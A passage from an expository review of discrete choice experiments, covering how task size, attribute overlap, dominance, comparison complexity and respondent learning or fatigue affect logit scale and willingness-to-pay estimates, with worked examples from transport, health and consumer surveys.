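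Adding an attribute could also lower the error variance, even though it gives respondents more to read. If commuters care about punctuality and the survey doesn't mention it, each will guess how punctual a route is, and their guesses will look like noise. Listing punctuality moves it from the error into V, the observed part of utility. *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) mentions a similar concern among researchers, that a survey may be too simple because it omits something important to the decision. *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* reports an experiment that included some attributes for only part of the sample and found that their presence changed both average utility and the variability of choices.

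Whether a new attribute adds noise therefore probably depends on whether people care about it. After studying which attributes the Sydney commuters ignored, Hensher similarly concluded that equating complexity with the amount of information can mislead, and that the relevance of the information is what counts.

DeShazo and Fermo's result comes from tasks that already had at least seven attributes. It gives little guidance on going from three to four.

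### Effects on willingness to pay

If larger tasks only add noise, willingness to pay should stay the same, because scale cancels out of a ratio of coefficients. Results from most studies that varied several features at once are consistent with this. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect on willingness to pay. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that accounting for the features' effect on error variance did not significantly change willingness to pay.

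Hensher (2006), in *Revealing Differences in Willingness to Pay due to the Dimensionality of Stated Choice Designs*, reached the same result for the value of saving travel time, but only after controlling for all the design features together. When he looked at one feature at a time, average willingness to pay differed with the number of attributes and with the number of options. This kind of disagreement is to be expected given the uneven table above.

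Chung and colleagues, however, report that varying the numbers of options and tasks can change willingness to pay. *Identifying differences in willingness to pay due to dimensionality in stated choice* (2009) compared equivalent route-choice experiments in Sydney, Santiago and Taichung. According to Contu's summary, more options raised the estimated value of travel time in Sydney and Taichung but lowered it in Santiago. Noise alone would not produce such shifts, and it is hard to think of a general effect of complexity that would reverse its sign in Santiago.

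In Hensher's working paper, ignoring the differences in scale between surveys inflated the value of travel time by about 2% for both free-flowing and congested time, and by 6.6% for total time. The range of the attribute levels was a greater worry, because commuters who saw a wide range of travel times put a lower value on saving time. Hensher remarked that an analyst could in principle design the survey to obtain a convenient value.

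### Lower ranks are noisier

A researcher can get more information from a large task by asking people to rank all the options instead of picking one. The standard model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. For options a, b, c and d in that order, the probability is

P(a, b, c, d) = [e^(μ₁V_a) / (e^(μ₁V_a) + e^(μ₁V_b) + e^(μ₁V_c) + e^(μ₁V_d))] × [e^(μ₂V_b) / (e^(μ₂V_b) + e^(μ₂V_c) + e^(μ₂V_d))] × [e^(μ₃V_c) / (e^(μ₃V_c) + e^(μ₃V_d))]

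If people rank the options by utility U, with independent Gumbel errors, then the scales for the first three ranks, μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃, are equal. Bradley and Daly tested this in 1994 by estimating a separate scale for each rank. Contu reports that the scale fell from the first rank to the later ones, so the later choices were noisier than the first.

Suppose a person ranks four options worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. At a constant scale of 1, she puts the right option first 64% of the time. If she does, she gets second place right 67% of the time, and if that is right too, she gets third place right 73% of the time. Her accuracy rises because each choice has fewer options than the one before. If the scale falls to 0.8 for the second choice and 0.6 for the third, her accuracy on those choices drops to 61% and 65%, and the chance that the whole ranking is correct falls from 31% to 25%.

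People may take less care in ordering options they would never choose, or they may tire before they reach the bottom of the list. The formula could also misrepresent how people rank. If someone first sets aside the worst option and then orders the middle ones, her easiest judgement is the one at the bottom of the list, and a model based on ranking from the top down will place the noise in the wrong part of the ranking.

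A fall in scale reduces the value of the extra information in a ranking. When an InstructGPT rater ranked nine responses, ten of the 36 pairs were between responses in the bottom five. If the utility gaps are the same, a model with a single scale treats a preference between the eighth and ninth responses and one between the first and second as equally reliable.

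## Overlap, dominance and closeness between options

Choices reveal only the product of scale and utility gap, so a nearly even split between two trains may mean that travellers value them almost equally or that the trains are hard to compare. Those who take the worse train lose little in the first case and may lose a lot in the second.

Choices can split evenly because the options are close in utility or because they are difficult to compare. Researchers often merge these explanations and treat any evenly split choice as a hard one. A small utility gap splits choices even when scale is constant, whereas a difficult comparison lowers scale, so choices split even when the gap is large.

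Comparing pairs with the same utility gap separates the effect of closeness from the effect of the number of attributes that differ. The commuters in the earlier example lose 0.04 in utility for every minute of travel. Trains A and B differ only in travel time, and A is 25 minutes faster, so the gap is 1. Trains C and D differ on six attributes. C is better on three, by a total of 3 in utility, and D is better on the other three, by a total of 2, so the gap is again 1. If only closeness matters, 73.1% of commuters choose the better train in each pair. If weighing six differences halves the scale, only 62.2% choose C.

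Real commuters, however, weigh the attributes differently. They all prefer A to B, but they may disagree about C and D without anyone making a mistake. A convincing test therefore needs people for whom the gap is the same for both pairs.

### Entropy

DeShazo and Fermo used several measures of how a task is arranged. Swait and Adamowicz wanted a single number for complexity, and took entropy from information theory:

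H = −Σ_j Q_j ln Q_j

Q_j is the probability of choosing option j that the estimated utilities imply at a scale of 1. Entropy reaches its maximum of ln J when all J options are equally good, which is 0.693 for two options and 1.099 for three. Two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.325. Adding an option that nobody wants hardly changes the entropy.

Scale then depends on entropy and its square:

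μ = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

Swait and Adamowicz expected error variance to be low when one option is clearly best, to rise as people have to make trade-offs, and to fall again when the options are almost equally good. They attributed the final fall to the similarity of the utilities, which is not very persuasive because similar utilities do not make the errors any smaller. When all the utilities are equal, people choose each option equally often whatever the scale, so tasks with nearly equal utilities provide little information about the scale.

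They tested the model on four records of real choices, such as yogurt purchases and commuting in São Paulo, and on six surveys. They rejected constant scale in eight of the ten data sets. In four of those eight (São Paulo commuters, courier services, apartments and one of the two orange juice studies), variance peaked at moderate entropy. In the other four (yogurt, moose hunting and two studies of camp sites), it fell steadily as entropy rose.

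In both groups, θ₁ is negative and θ₂ positive, so all eight fitted curves have a peak in variance, at an entropy between 0.31 and 0.91. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that the four studies with steadily falling variance may have contained no easy tasks, so their data would cover only entropies above the peak. None of the eight studies supports the simple idea that choices get noisier the more evenly matched the options are.

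Entropy had no significant effect in the two remaining data sets. In the data on canoeing sites, entropy ranged only from 1.04 to 1.32, so there was little variation from which to estimate an effect. Limited variation does not explain the result for bundles of orange juice, where entropy covered almost the whole possible range.

### The orange juice estimates

For the first orange juice study, θ₁ is −3.225 and θ₂ is 2.963. Scale is lowest where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

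H = 3.225 / (2 × 2.963) = 0.544

At that point μ is 0.416, so the error variance is almost six times as high as in a task with zero entropy.

Each task offered four juices, so entropy is 0.544 if, for example, the favourite has a Q of 86.5% and the other three have 4.5% each. These options are not close, yet the model's estimated noise is highest at this entropy. With the scale at 0.416, the model predicts that only 53% of people choose the favourite.

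If the favourite becomes less attractive, so that its Q is 50% and the other three have 16.7% each, entropy rises to 1.24 and scale to 1.76, and the favourite's predicted share is 70%. The model therefore implies that improving a juice can lose it customers, as when its utility lead over each rival grows from 1.1 to 3.0. This is hard to believe of people buying orange juice. More likely, the quadratic has absorbed something else, such as differences in taste or a utility that is not linear in the attributes.

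### What entropy cannot separate

Entropy is calculated from the same utilities that the model is used to estimate. This is a serious problem with two options, because entropy then depends only on the gap between their utilities. If scale is a function of entropy, scale times the gap also depends only on the gap, so letting scale vary with entropy only changes the shape of the curve that links the gap to the choice share. A different error distribution or a curved utility function could change it in the same way.

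The identification argument for the heteroscedastic logit required the same attributes to appear at different values of z, the features that drive scale. Here z changes whenever the gap between the options does. A third option helps somewhat because it can change a task's entropy without changing the gap between the other two. But the analyst still relies heavily on having the right formula for utility.

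As Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge, differences in taste could also pass for differences in scale here. (They add that the reverse can happen too, when a model of varied tastes picks up the effects of complexity.)

Even with perfect estimates, entropy would not capture difficulty in the sense used here. Trains A and B have the same utility gap as C and D, so both pairs have an entropy of 0.582 and the model has to give them the same scale. It cannot account for whatever makes six opposing differences harder to weigh than one.

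### Dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, use an example to show how entropy can miss dominance. Two routes both cost $1, but one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 11. If each extra minute lowers utility by 0.2, the entropy is 0.688, just short of the maximum for two options. By that measure the task is about as complex as a choice between two options can be, even though it involves no trade-off between time and cost.

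Bliemer and colleagues give two reasons to expect a higher scale when one option dominates. First, differences in taste stop mattering. If two routes cost the same, people all pick the faster one, however much they care about time, whereas in other tasks the variation in how they weigh time and cost ends up in the error term. Second, people make fewer mistakes when they have no trade-off to make.

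In an online survey, 360 people each made 16 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. In one task, a route was 5 minutes faster than the other at the same price, and 98.3% of respondents chose it. In another, a route was 15 minutes faster but cost $1 more, and 63.3% chose it. The utility weights estimated from the tasks without a dominant route are −0.143 per minute and −1.17 per dollar, so the faster route's utility advantage is 0.72 in the first task and 0.98 in the second. A logit model with constant scale therefore predicts that 67% and 73% will choose the faster route, which reverses the observed order.

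This resembles the test with the four trains, and closeness clearly does not explain the result. Difficulty might, but so might the respondents' preferences. Someone who values her time at less than $4 an hour should refuse to pay $1 to save 15 minutes. If 37% of the respondents valued their time at less than that, the second result would involve no noise.

When Bliemer and colleagues let scale vary with the degree of dominance, it was 27–42% higher in tasks with a dominant route. After they removed the 51 respondents who had ever chosen a dominated route, the estimate jumped to 8 to 20 times as high. Much of that jump is mechanical, because everyone left in the sample had always chosen the dominant route, and a logit can reproduce a share of 100% only with an infinite scale. In the full sample, 75 of the roughly 2,700 choices in these tasks (2.8%) were for dominated routes, which a few careless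 respondents could account for. The size of the dominance effect therefore depends heavily on how the analyst treats such respondents.

Dominance is common unless the researcher screens for it. With two options and two attributes of four levels each, 72% of all possible tasks contain a dominant option, and with four attributes 30% do. Bliemer and colleagues simulated surveys in which about 70% of tasks had a dominant route that everyone took. A constant-scale logit gave coefficients almost twice their true size. The estimated value of time was only slightly too high, at about $10.50 an hour instead of $10, because the time and cost coefficients were inflated by similar proportions.

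### Comparison complexity

Dominance is one end of a range. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure for the whole of it. For options x and y, it is

r = |Σ_k β_k(x_k − y_k)| / Σ_k |β_k(x_k − y_k)|

The numerator is the utility gap. The denominator adds up the differences on all attributes without letting advantages and disadvantages cancel. The ratio r is 1 when one option dominates, and it approaches 0 when large advantages almost balance large disadvantages. In their theory, the probability of choosing the better option depends only on r and rises with it.

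The ratio and entropy disagree about which comparisons are hard:

| Pair of trains | Utility gap | Entropy | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 25 minutes faster | 1 | 0.582 | 1 |
| C is better by 3 and worse by 2, over six attributes | 1 | 0.582 | 0.2 |
| One train is 1 minute faster | 0.04 | 0.693 | 1 |

The third pair is the most complex by entropy, but by Shubatt and Yang's ratio it is as easy as the first, and the second pair is the hardest.

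Their theory also predicts that a comparison gets easier if someone does part of the adding up in advance. If every attribute has a weight of 1, (10, 7, 9) is better than (3, 15, 5) by 3. The attributes differ by 7, 8 and 4, so r is 3/19 = 0.16. Moving 7 points from the first attribute to the second turns the first option into (3, 14, 9). It is still better by 3, but the differences are now 0, 1 and 4, so r rises to 3/5 = 0.6.

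Bliemer and colleagues derive nearly the same measure in a different way. They define an option's regret as the total amount by which the other options beat it, attribute by attribute, and they make scale depend on the smallest regret in the task divided by the average regret. With two options, this ratio equals 1 − r. The two models treat closeness differently. Bliemer and colleagues multiply scale by the utility gap, so a larger gap still makes people more likely to choose the better option. Shubatt and Yang's formula implies that people choose a train that is one minute faster as reliably as one that is 25 minutes faster. That is plausible when both times are printed in a table, but much less so when people have to judge quality for themselves.

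Shubatt and Yang tested the theory with choices that did not depend on taste. Participants chose between phone plans on behalf of a customer whose data usage they knew, and could earn a bonus that depended on how much money their choice saved. The plans had two to four attributes, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte, and one plan was always cheaper over the year. The experiment covered 662 problems, with an average of 37 choices recorded for each. People chose the more expensive plan about 5% of the time when r was close to 1, and about five times as often when r was lowest. This relationship did not change after controlling for the difference in cost.

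This is the best evidence that difficulty is separate from closeness, since all participants had the same objective and the researchers knew the right answer. But the task also tested arithmetic. Someone choosing a park to visit does not have to multiply anything, though she may be unsure how much she cares about each attribute, which could make trade-offs even harder. Even for phone plans, r left much of the predictable variation unexplained. Shubatt and Yang's model captured about 70% of the variation between problems that a flexible machine-learning model could predict.

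### The same pattern in lotteries

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, find something similar in choices between lotteries. They measure the area between the two lotteries' cumulative distributions and subtract the difference in expected value. The result, which they call excess dissimilarity, is zero when one lottery is at least as good as the other at every point of the distribution.

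In two choices between a sure amount and a lottery, the sure amount exceeded the lottery's expected value by about $7. The first choice was between a sure $25 and a lottery that pays $18 with probability 99% and $33 otherwise. Excess dissimilarity was about 0.2, and 9% of people chose the lottery. The second was between a sure $26 and a lottery that pays $8 with probability 75% and $52 otherwise. Excess dissimilarity was 13, and 42% chose the lottery.

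These problems come from a set of seven that Enke and Shubatt picked as illustrations. In six of them, the difference in expected value is close to 7, while the share choosing the worse lottery ranges from 4% to 43%. In the seventh, the difference is 0.8 and the share is 41%. When the comparison was already hard, bringing the lotteries much closer in value did not visibly change the share choosing the worse one.

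Some people may like long shots, so choosing the $52 gamble may not be a mistake. Enke and Shubatt therefore ran a separate experiment with 2,220 problems that offered participants a bonus for identifying the lottery with the higher average payout. Excess dissimilarity alone accounted for more than three times as much of the predictable variation in error rates as the closeness of the expected values. They then used these error rates to build an index of complexity and applied it to ordinary lottery choices. Letting the noise in a logit model depend on complexity improved the fit by 14%, a larger gain than they got from adding all the features of prospect theory, the leading psychological model of choice under risk.

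Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001) reached a compatible result for consumer products in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, with three to seven options and three or seven attributes. They measured accuracy by how much people's choices improved on random picking, as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. Accuracy rose with the difference in utility between products. It also depended on how much a product's utility varied across attributes, and on whether products tended to be strong on the same attributes.

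The effect of the utility difference is not evidence about scale, because this measure of accuracy rises with the utility difference even when scale is constant. With two options, the measure equals 2P − 1, where P is the probability of choosing the better one, so at a constant scale of 1 it rises from 46% to 76% when the utility difference grows from 1 to 2. The other two effects do suggest that trade-offs matter. Conlon and colleagues found no effect of the number of options and attributes, although most of the experiments on task size did find one. Perhaps extra attributes reduce accuracy mainly by creating more trade-offs, which this study measured separately.

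### Experiments with overlap

A researcher can reduce trade-offs directly by giving the options the same level on some attributes. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. Each respondent had 21 tasks, each showing two health states described by five attributes, such as mobility and pain, with five levels each. Some respondents saw pairs without overlap, and others saw pairs that matched on three attributes. Some versions also used colour, either shades of purple to show how severe a problem was or highlighting to show where the two states differed.

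Overlap alone raised scale by 30%, and overlap with colour raised it by more than 60%. If someone picks the better of two options 73.1% of the time without these aids, they would pick it 78.6% of the time with overlap and at least 83.2% of the time with both, given the same utility gap. The survey dropout rate also fell, from 13.7% with neither aid to 9.6% with overlap and 7–8% with both. As with larger tasks, selective dropout may hide part of the effect on consistency.

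Overlap probably also made the options closer in utility. Three of the five attributes no longer differed between options, so the typical utility gap should shrink unless the differences on the other two grew. Respondents could then split more evenly between the options while choosing more consistently. An analyst who judged difficulty by how often respondents disagreed might conclude that overlap had made the tasks harder.

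The gain may not all come from reduced noise. According to *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, respondents considered only two of the five attributes on average when the design had neither overlap nor colour coding, three when it had one of them, and four when it had both. Ignoring an attribute changes the weights in β, so part of the measured rise in scale could come from people using more of the information. That would also be an improvement for a researcher who wants to know how people value all five attributes.

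### Statistical efficiency against consistency

Researchers have a reason to avoid overlap. A statistically efficient design is one that produces small standard errors for a given number of answers. In a two-option logit, the information that one choice provides about the weight of attribute k is

I_k = μ² · P(1 − P) · d_k²

where d_k is the difference between the options on that attribute. If they overlap on it, d_k is zero and the choice reveals nothing about its weight. The formula rewards large differences, and it rewards choice probabilities near 50%. A design can have both if it sets large advantages against large disadvantages so that they nearly cancel, which is what makes Shubatt and Yang's ratio low. When Bliemer and colleagues let their software search freely for an efficient design, it pushed the routes towards the extremes of time and cost.

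The calculation behind such designs normally treats μ as fixed. Louviere, Islam and colleagues tested that assumption in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (2008), using 44 experiments in two product categories that varied the number of attributes and the differences between their levels. Respondents answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose, whatever the number of attributes and even after allowing for differences in preferences. A press summary, *Too many choices can spoil the research* (2008), presents this as showing that people become less consistent when they get more choices, which is misleading because the experiments varied how the options differed.

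Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016), in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, looked for similar effects without assuming an error distribution. In four data sets, they checked for each respondent whether some set of weights could predict all their choices. The design appeared to influence how often this was possible. However, the measure is hard to interpret because some designs make a perfect fit easier to find even if people answer in the same way.

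Jonker and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how overlap affects the information each task provides. If three of five attributes match in every task, each attribute differs in only 40% of tasks on average. The 30% rise in scale with overlap alone multiplies the information in each remaining comparison by 1.3² = 1.69, so the total for each attribute is 0.4 × 1.69 = 68% of what it is without overlap. With overlap and colour, scale rises by 60% and the total is 0.4 × 1.6² = 102%, about the same as in the plain design. This estimate ignores changes in the choice probabilities and in the size of the differences, as well as the answers saved by lower dropout.

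## Learning and fatigue over a sequence of choices

The size and layout of a task affect how reliably people choose, and its place in the series each person answers may matter too. Most studies that looked for respondent fatigue, a long-standing worry among survey researchers, either found none or found that choices grew more consistent over the series.

### Learning, fatigue and boredom

*Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes institutional learning, in which people work out how the survey operates, from value learning, in which they work out what they want. Value learning matters most for unfamiliar goods, such as the protection of a rare trout, because few people have considered what they would pay for them. According to the economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, people form stable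 preferences through practice, so their first choices may reflect those preferences poorly.

Respondents can become less consistent because answering has worn them out (fatigue) or because they have lost interest (boredom). Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, use "fatigue" for both, because both lower the scale and an analyst cannot separate them in practice.

Learning how the survey works and learning about one's own values both make choices steadier, so a rise in scale does not distinguish between them. Scale also reflects only the net effect of everything that influences it. If learning raises scale by 10% between the fifth task and the tenth while fatigue lowers it by 10%, the analyst will see almost no change. The speed of a change is a clue to the kind of learning, since people can probably learn how a survey works in a task or two. A shift in the relative weights of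 the attributes suggests value learning, but then more than scale has changed.

### Estimating scale by position

The most flexible method gives each position t its own scale:

P_t(i) = exp(μ_t·β'x_it) / Σ_j exp(μ_t·β'x_jt), with μ₁ = 1

This model is the heteroscedastic logit with a separate indicator in z for every position after the first. With 16 tasks, the model has 15 scales to estimate, so the likelihood-ratio test against constant scale has 15 degrees of freedom.

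Each of these scales is estimated from one choice per person, so the estimates are imprecise. In a survey of 237 Sydney commuters that Hess and colleagues analysed, the 16th task had a scale of 1.34, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.96 to 1.72. The scales of later tasks are measured relative to the first task, so any chance error in that task affects all of them. In a survey of 397 people about rail travel, the likelihood-ratio test did not reject constant scale at the 5% level, even though all 14 later tasks had an estimated scale above 1, a pattern that suggests learning.

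A smooth curve needs fewer coefficients:

ln μ_t = γ₁(t − 1) + γ₂(t − 1)²

The estimates are more precise, but the curve can indicate fatigue where there is none. Suppose that respondents do not tire, and that scale rises by 22% over the first five of 16 tasks and then stays constant. A quadratic fitted to the logarithm of scale by least squares still peaks at task 11 and then falls by about 5%.

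For either method, the researcher must randomise the order of the tasks. If everyone gets the same order and the first task happens to have a dominant option, scale will start high and then drop, which looks like fatigue. Bliemer and colleagues found that dominance raised scale by 27–42%, more than most estimates of the effect of position. With a random order, every position contains the same mixture of easy and hard tasks. Hess and colleagues doubt that all, or even most, earlier studies of fatigue met this requirement.

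### Position and the number of tasks

Comparing a group that gets five tasks with a group that gets 17 does not measure the effect of a task's position, because the longer survey also includes the early tasks.

Suppose scale rises by 38% between the first task and the ninth, then falls symmetrically to its starting level by the 17th. Average scale is 1.14 over the first five tasks, 1.24 over the first nine and 1.23 over all 17. A 17-task survey would therefore produce more consistent data than a five-task survey, even though its last task is as noisy as its first.

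Hess and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Bech and colleagues, who gave respondents 5, 9, 13 or 17 tasks. Scale was higher with nine tasks than with five, but slightly lower with 17 than with five. Either scale fell more steeply than in the example, or the length of the survey itself had an effect. People who know they face 17 questions may put less effort into each from the start. Comparing the fifth task across surveys of different lengths would show whether they do. Campbell and colleagues avoided such pacing by telling respondents to expect a sequence of tasks without saying how many.

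Other comparisons of survey length also suggest small effects. Hanley and colleagues found no significant difference between respondents given four tasks and those given eight. In Caussade and colleagues' study, the number of tasks affected error variance less than any other design feature. Chung and colleagues estimated that six tasks are best, but that number is on the low side and comes from one experiment.

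### From Bradley and Daly to Hess and colleagues

Bradley and Daly's 1994 study is the usual reference for fatigue. Respondents made up to 16 choices between two options, 13 on average, and scale fell significantly over the sequence. Hess and colleagues suggest that the design may have caused this. Each respondent saw random pairs from their own random set of nine options until their answers implied a full ranking. The same option could therefore appear repeatedly, which may have bored people. The number of tasks also depended on the answers, so respondents who reached the 16th task may have differed from those who finished earlier.

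Hess and colleagues looked for the same decline in nine samples from five transport surveys, all with a randomised task order. They estimated a scale for each position, first with an ordinary logit and then with a mixed logit, which lets the attribute weights vary from person to person. Averaging their estimates over each half of the series (and leaving out the middle task of the 15) gives the change in scale from the first half to the second:

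| Sample | People | Tasks | Change, logit | Change, mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | +1% | +1% |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | +7% | 0% |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | +16% | +12% |
| Rail travel and safety | 397 | 15 | +22% | −9% |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | +12% | +74% |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | +4% | +56% |
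| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | +12% | +28% |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | +3% | +4% |
| Commuters in another Australian city | 304 | 16 | +23% | +35% |

In the ordinary logit, scale was higher in the second half in all nine samples. The increases are modest. A 23% rise in scale would take someone who picks the better of two options 73.1% of the time in the first half to 77.4% in the second. The large Danish figures in the last column and the table's one decline are based on imprecise estimates, and the decline comes largely from a single high value at the fourth task. Still, the table provides little evidence of general fatigue.

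The results for the Danish non-commuters also suggest that scale can be high even when people barely compare the options. Their scale fell by 65% between the first task and the second, then partly recovered. Hess and colleagues attribute the drop to the first task, in which unusually many people chose the option on the left. Those choices were easy to predict, so the estimated scale was high, but the people who made them may hardly have compared the routes.

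Allowing for changes in scale barely affected estimates of willingness to pay. The estimated value of an hour's travel time went from $11.45 to $11.44 in the first Atlanta sample, and from 55.5 to 53.4 crowns for the Danish commuters. In eight of the nine samples, however, separate models for each task fitted significantly better than a common model with varying scale, so the attribute weights probably changed as well.

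### Is the first choice the hardest?

If people mainly need to learn how the survey works, most of the improvement should come at the start. Carlsson, Mørkbak and Olsen tested this in *The first time is the hardest* with 16 choices between chicken breast filets. The last eight tasks were identical to the first eight, so a difference between the halves cannot come from one half having easier tasks.

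Error variance was lower in the second half of the choice sequence. Carlsson and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first task, which was significantly noisier than all the later ones, and they found no fatigue. Willingness to pay for two of the four attributes also rose between the halves, but these differences became insignificant when they excluded the first task. They conclude that people were learning about the survey more than about their preferences. If so, a practice question would remove most of the extra error variance.

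The pattern is less simple in other data. In a Dutch survey about meals, scale was 8–11% lower in the second task than in the first, but returned to its starting level by the third or fourth. This happened in three separate groups of respondents, although the drop was within the margin of error in each. The researchers suspected that some people make an effort on the first question and then stop.

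### Do all respondents change?

A curve of scale by choice position describes the whole sample, so it could rise because everyone's choices become a little more consistent, or because a few people who were choosing at random begin to pay attention.

Campbell and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a survey of 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Each respondent made 16 choices about conserving five rare fish species in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. Each time, they could pick one of two conservation schemes, which would raise their taxes, or do nothing and let all five species die out.

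In a model that applied the same pattern to everyone, scale was about 12% lower in the last four tasks than in the four before them. Campbell and colleagues then divided respondents into latent classes, which are groups whose sizes can be estimated even though the analyst cannot directly identify their members. Some classes kept the same preferences and scale throughout, while in others one or the other changed between the early, middle and late tasks. About 66% of respondents showed no change in either, around 17% changed their preferences, and about as many changed their scale. The latent class model fitted far better than the one with a common pattern.

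Strangely, however, the people whose scale changed were more consistent in the early tasks than in the middle ones, the opposite of learning. Their scale was more than 15 times as high in the early tasks, which made their choices almost perfectly predictable. Perhaps they began with a simple rule, such as always taking the cheaper scheme, and abandoned it later. Their scale in the last four tasks was higher still, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. Campbell and colleagues also tried several ways of dividing the tasks into phases and kept the one that generally fitted best. The finding that most people were stable is therefore more credible than the details of how the rest changed.

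### A scale that moves between states

Fixed phases assume that everyone who learns or tires does so at the same point in the survey. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, drop that assumption. In their model, each person is in one of several hidden states at every task, and each state has its own scale. (Their paper uses "scale" for the size of the error, so a high value there means noisy choices. The figures below use the opposite convention, as elsewhere.)

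The application has three states. In the learning state, scale is zero and people choose at random. In the steady state, scale is 1. In the fatigue state, it is zero again. A person can start in any state, and before each new task she either stays in that state or moves to the next. The probability of moving depends only on her current state, which makes this a Markov process.

The analyst never observes the states, so the model considers every path that a person could have taken:

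P(her choices) = Σ_paths P(path) × P(her choices | path)

With 18 tasks there are 173 possible paths. Someone might spend four tasks learning and then stay steady to the end, or start steady and tire after the 15th task. The model also lets attribute weights vary between people, and the likelihood averages over that variation too. Without this step, someone with unusual tastes would look like someone choosing at random.

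Castelein and colleagues applied the model to the Dutch meal survey, in which more than 3,500 people made up to 18 choices between two meals that differed in price, cooking time, taste and health. One group saw only whether each meal was healthy. A second group saw figures for calories, fat and salt, with an explanation of what counts as healthy, and a third saw the same figures without the explanation. The order of the tasks was random.

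In a conventional model with one curve for everybody, scale rises. Averaged over positions, it was 23%, 26% and 32% higher in the last nine tasks than in the first nine in the three groups. The model with hidden states attributes most of this to a minority:

| | Health label | Figures, explained | Figures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in the learning state | 17.4% | 21.8% | 27.3% |
| Start in the steady state | 81.4% | 76.5% | 71.3% |
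| Start in the fatigue state | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Chance of tiring before each new task | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Respondents who began in the learning state stayed there for five or six tasks on average. By the last task, only about 5% of the health-label group were in the fatigue state. For that group, the model with hidden states fitted better than the single curve with 13 fewer coefficients.

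No individual improved gradually, and most did not change at all, but the average curve does not show this. In the health-label group, when the utility gap is 1, 81.4% of people pick the better meal with probability 73.1% at the first task and the rest choose at random, so the overall share picking the better meal is 68.8%. By the 18th task, nearly all the learners have become steady and a few people have tired, which brings the share to about 71.8%. An analyst who fitted a single curve would conclude that scale had risen from 0.79 to 0.93.

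Ignoring such differences also biases the attribute weights. Castelein and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each answered 15 tasks. Of these people, 20% started out learning and 10% started out tired. For a true weight of 1, a model with constant scale gave 0.76, and a model with one scale curve for everyone gave 0.94. When the simulated people's scale never changed, the single-curve model gave 1.17. This estimate was too high because the researchers expressed the weights relative to the least noisy task, and the lowest of 15 imprecise noise estimates is usually too low by chance.

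The hidden states are still a simplification. In this version of the model, respondents cannot recover from a lapse, and inattentive respondents always choose completely at random. Someone who tires and starts looking only at the price would fit neither the steady state nor the fatigue state well.

### Does scale rise and then fall?

Several studies report learning followed by fatigue. Hess and colleagues cite Caussade and colleagues, who found learning over the first nine tasks, and a 2006 study by Hu, which found the turning point at six. Raffaelli and colleagues found that learning dominated during the first ten of 16 tasks. These turning points vary too much for any of them to be a good rule for survey designers, and some may result from the shape of the fitted curve.

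Estimates by task position give only weak support for a fall in scale late in the sequence. In Hess and colleagues' three samples with 16 tasks, scale in the last four tasks, compared with the preceding four, was 9% lower in one sample, 6% lower in another and 5% higher in the third. Phillips and colleagues found lower scale in the second half of a 12-task survey. But in a 16-task survey by Bateman and colleagues, the last task was the most reliable and the least reliable tasks were in the middle.

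Fatigue may depend on whether people take the survey by mail or online. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, used both methods to ask about high-speed internet service. Mail respondents stayed consistent, while the quality of the online answers declined. Mail respondents can put the questionnaire aside and return to it, which might protect them from fatigue. Online surveys do not always produce a decline, though. The Dutch respondents belonged to an internet panel, and their average scale rose.

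The results disagree partly because the models differ. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) estimated a scale for each of 26 tasks about managing Polish forests. They showed that the size of the apparent order effects depends on whether the model allows for differences between people in preferences and scale. The transport surveys show the same dependence, with one sample changing from a 22% rise to a 9% fall in the mixed-logit column.

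Together, these studies suggest that an early rise in scale is more likely than not. The rise is typically between 0 and 30% over a series of 8 to 18 tasks. Scale may fall later, but in series of this length the fall is usually smaller than the rise.

### Series of more than 30 tasks

Evidence on longer series is limited. Brazell and Louviere's 1996 working paper, which according to Hess and colleagues covers 96 tasks, suggests that scale rises up to a point and then declines. This is the most direct evidence of eventual fatigue, but it comes from a single study, and survey methods have changed since then.

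Gajderowicz and Grotkowska (2019), in *Polarization of Tastes*, gave students and recent graduates in Warsaw a longer sequence, of 144 tasks. In each task, participants ranked four job offers and the option of taking none of them. The tasks came in nine sessions of 16, and 643 of the 801 people who started completed all nine.

Gajderowicz and Grotkowska did not report scale by position, but their estimates give some indication of it. The average weight on wages grew over the series, while the weights on most other attributes stayed fairly constant. If choices had become less consistent overall, all the weights would have shrunk. People also answered much faster by the end, so faster answers alone do not show that choices had become random.

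Differences between people grew, too, while each person's own valuations remained comparatively stable. In any long series of choices, growing disagreement between people would appear as growing noise in a logit with one set of weights for all respondents. An analyst could then report fatigue when respondents had only become surer of what they wanted.

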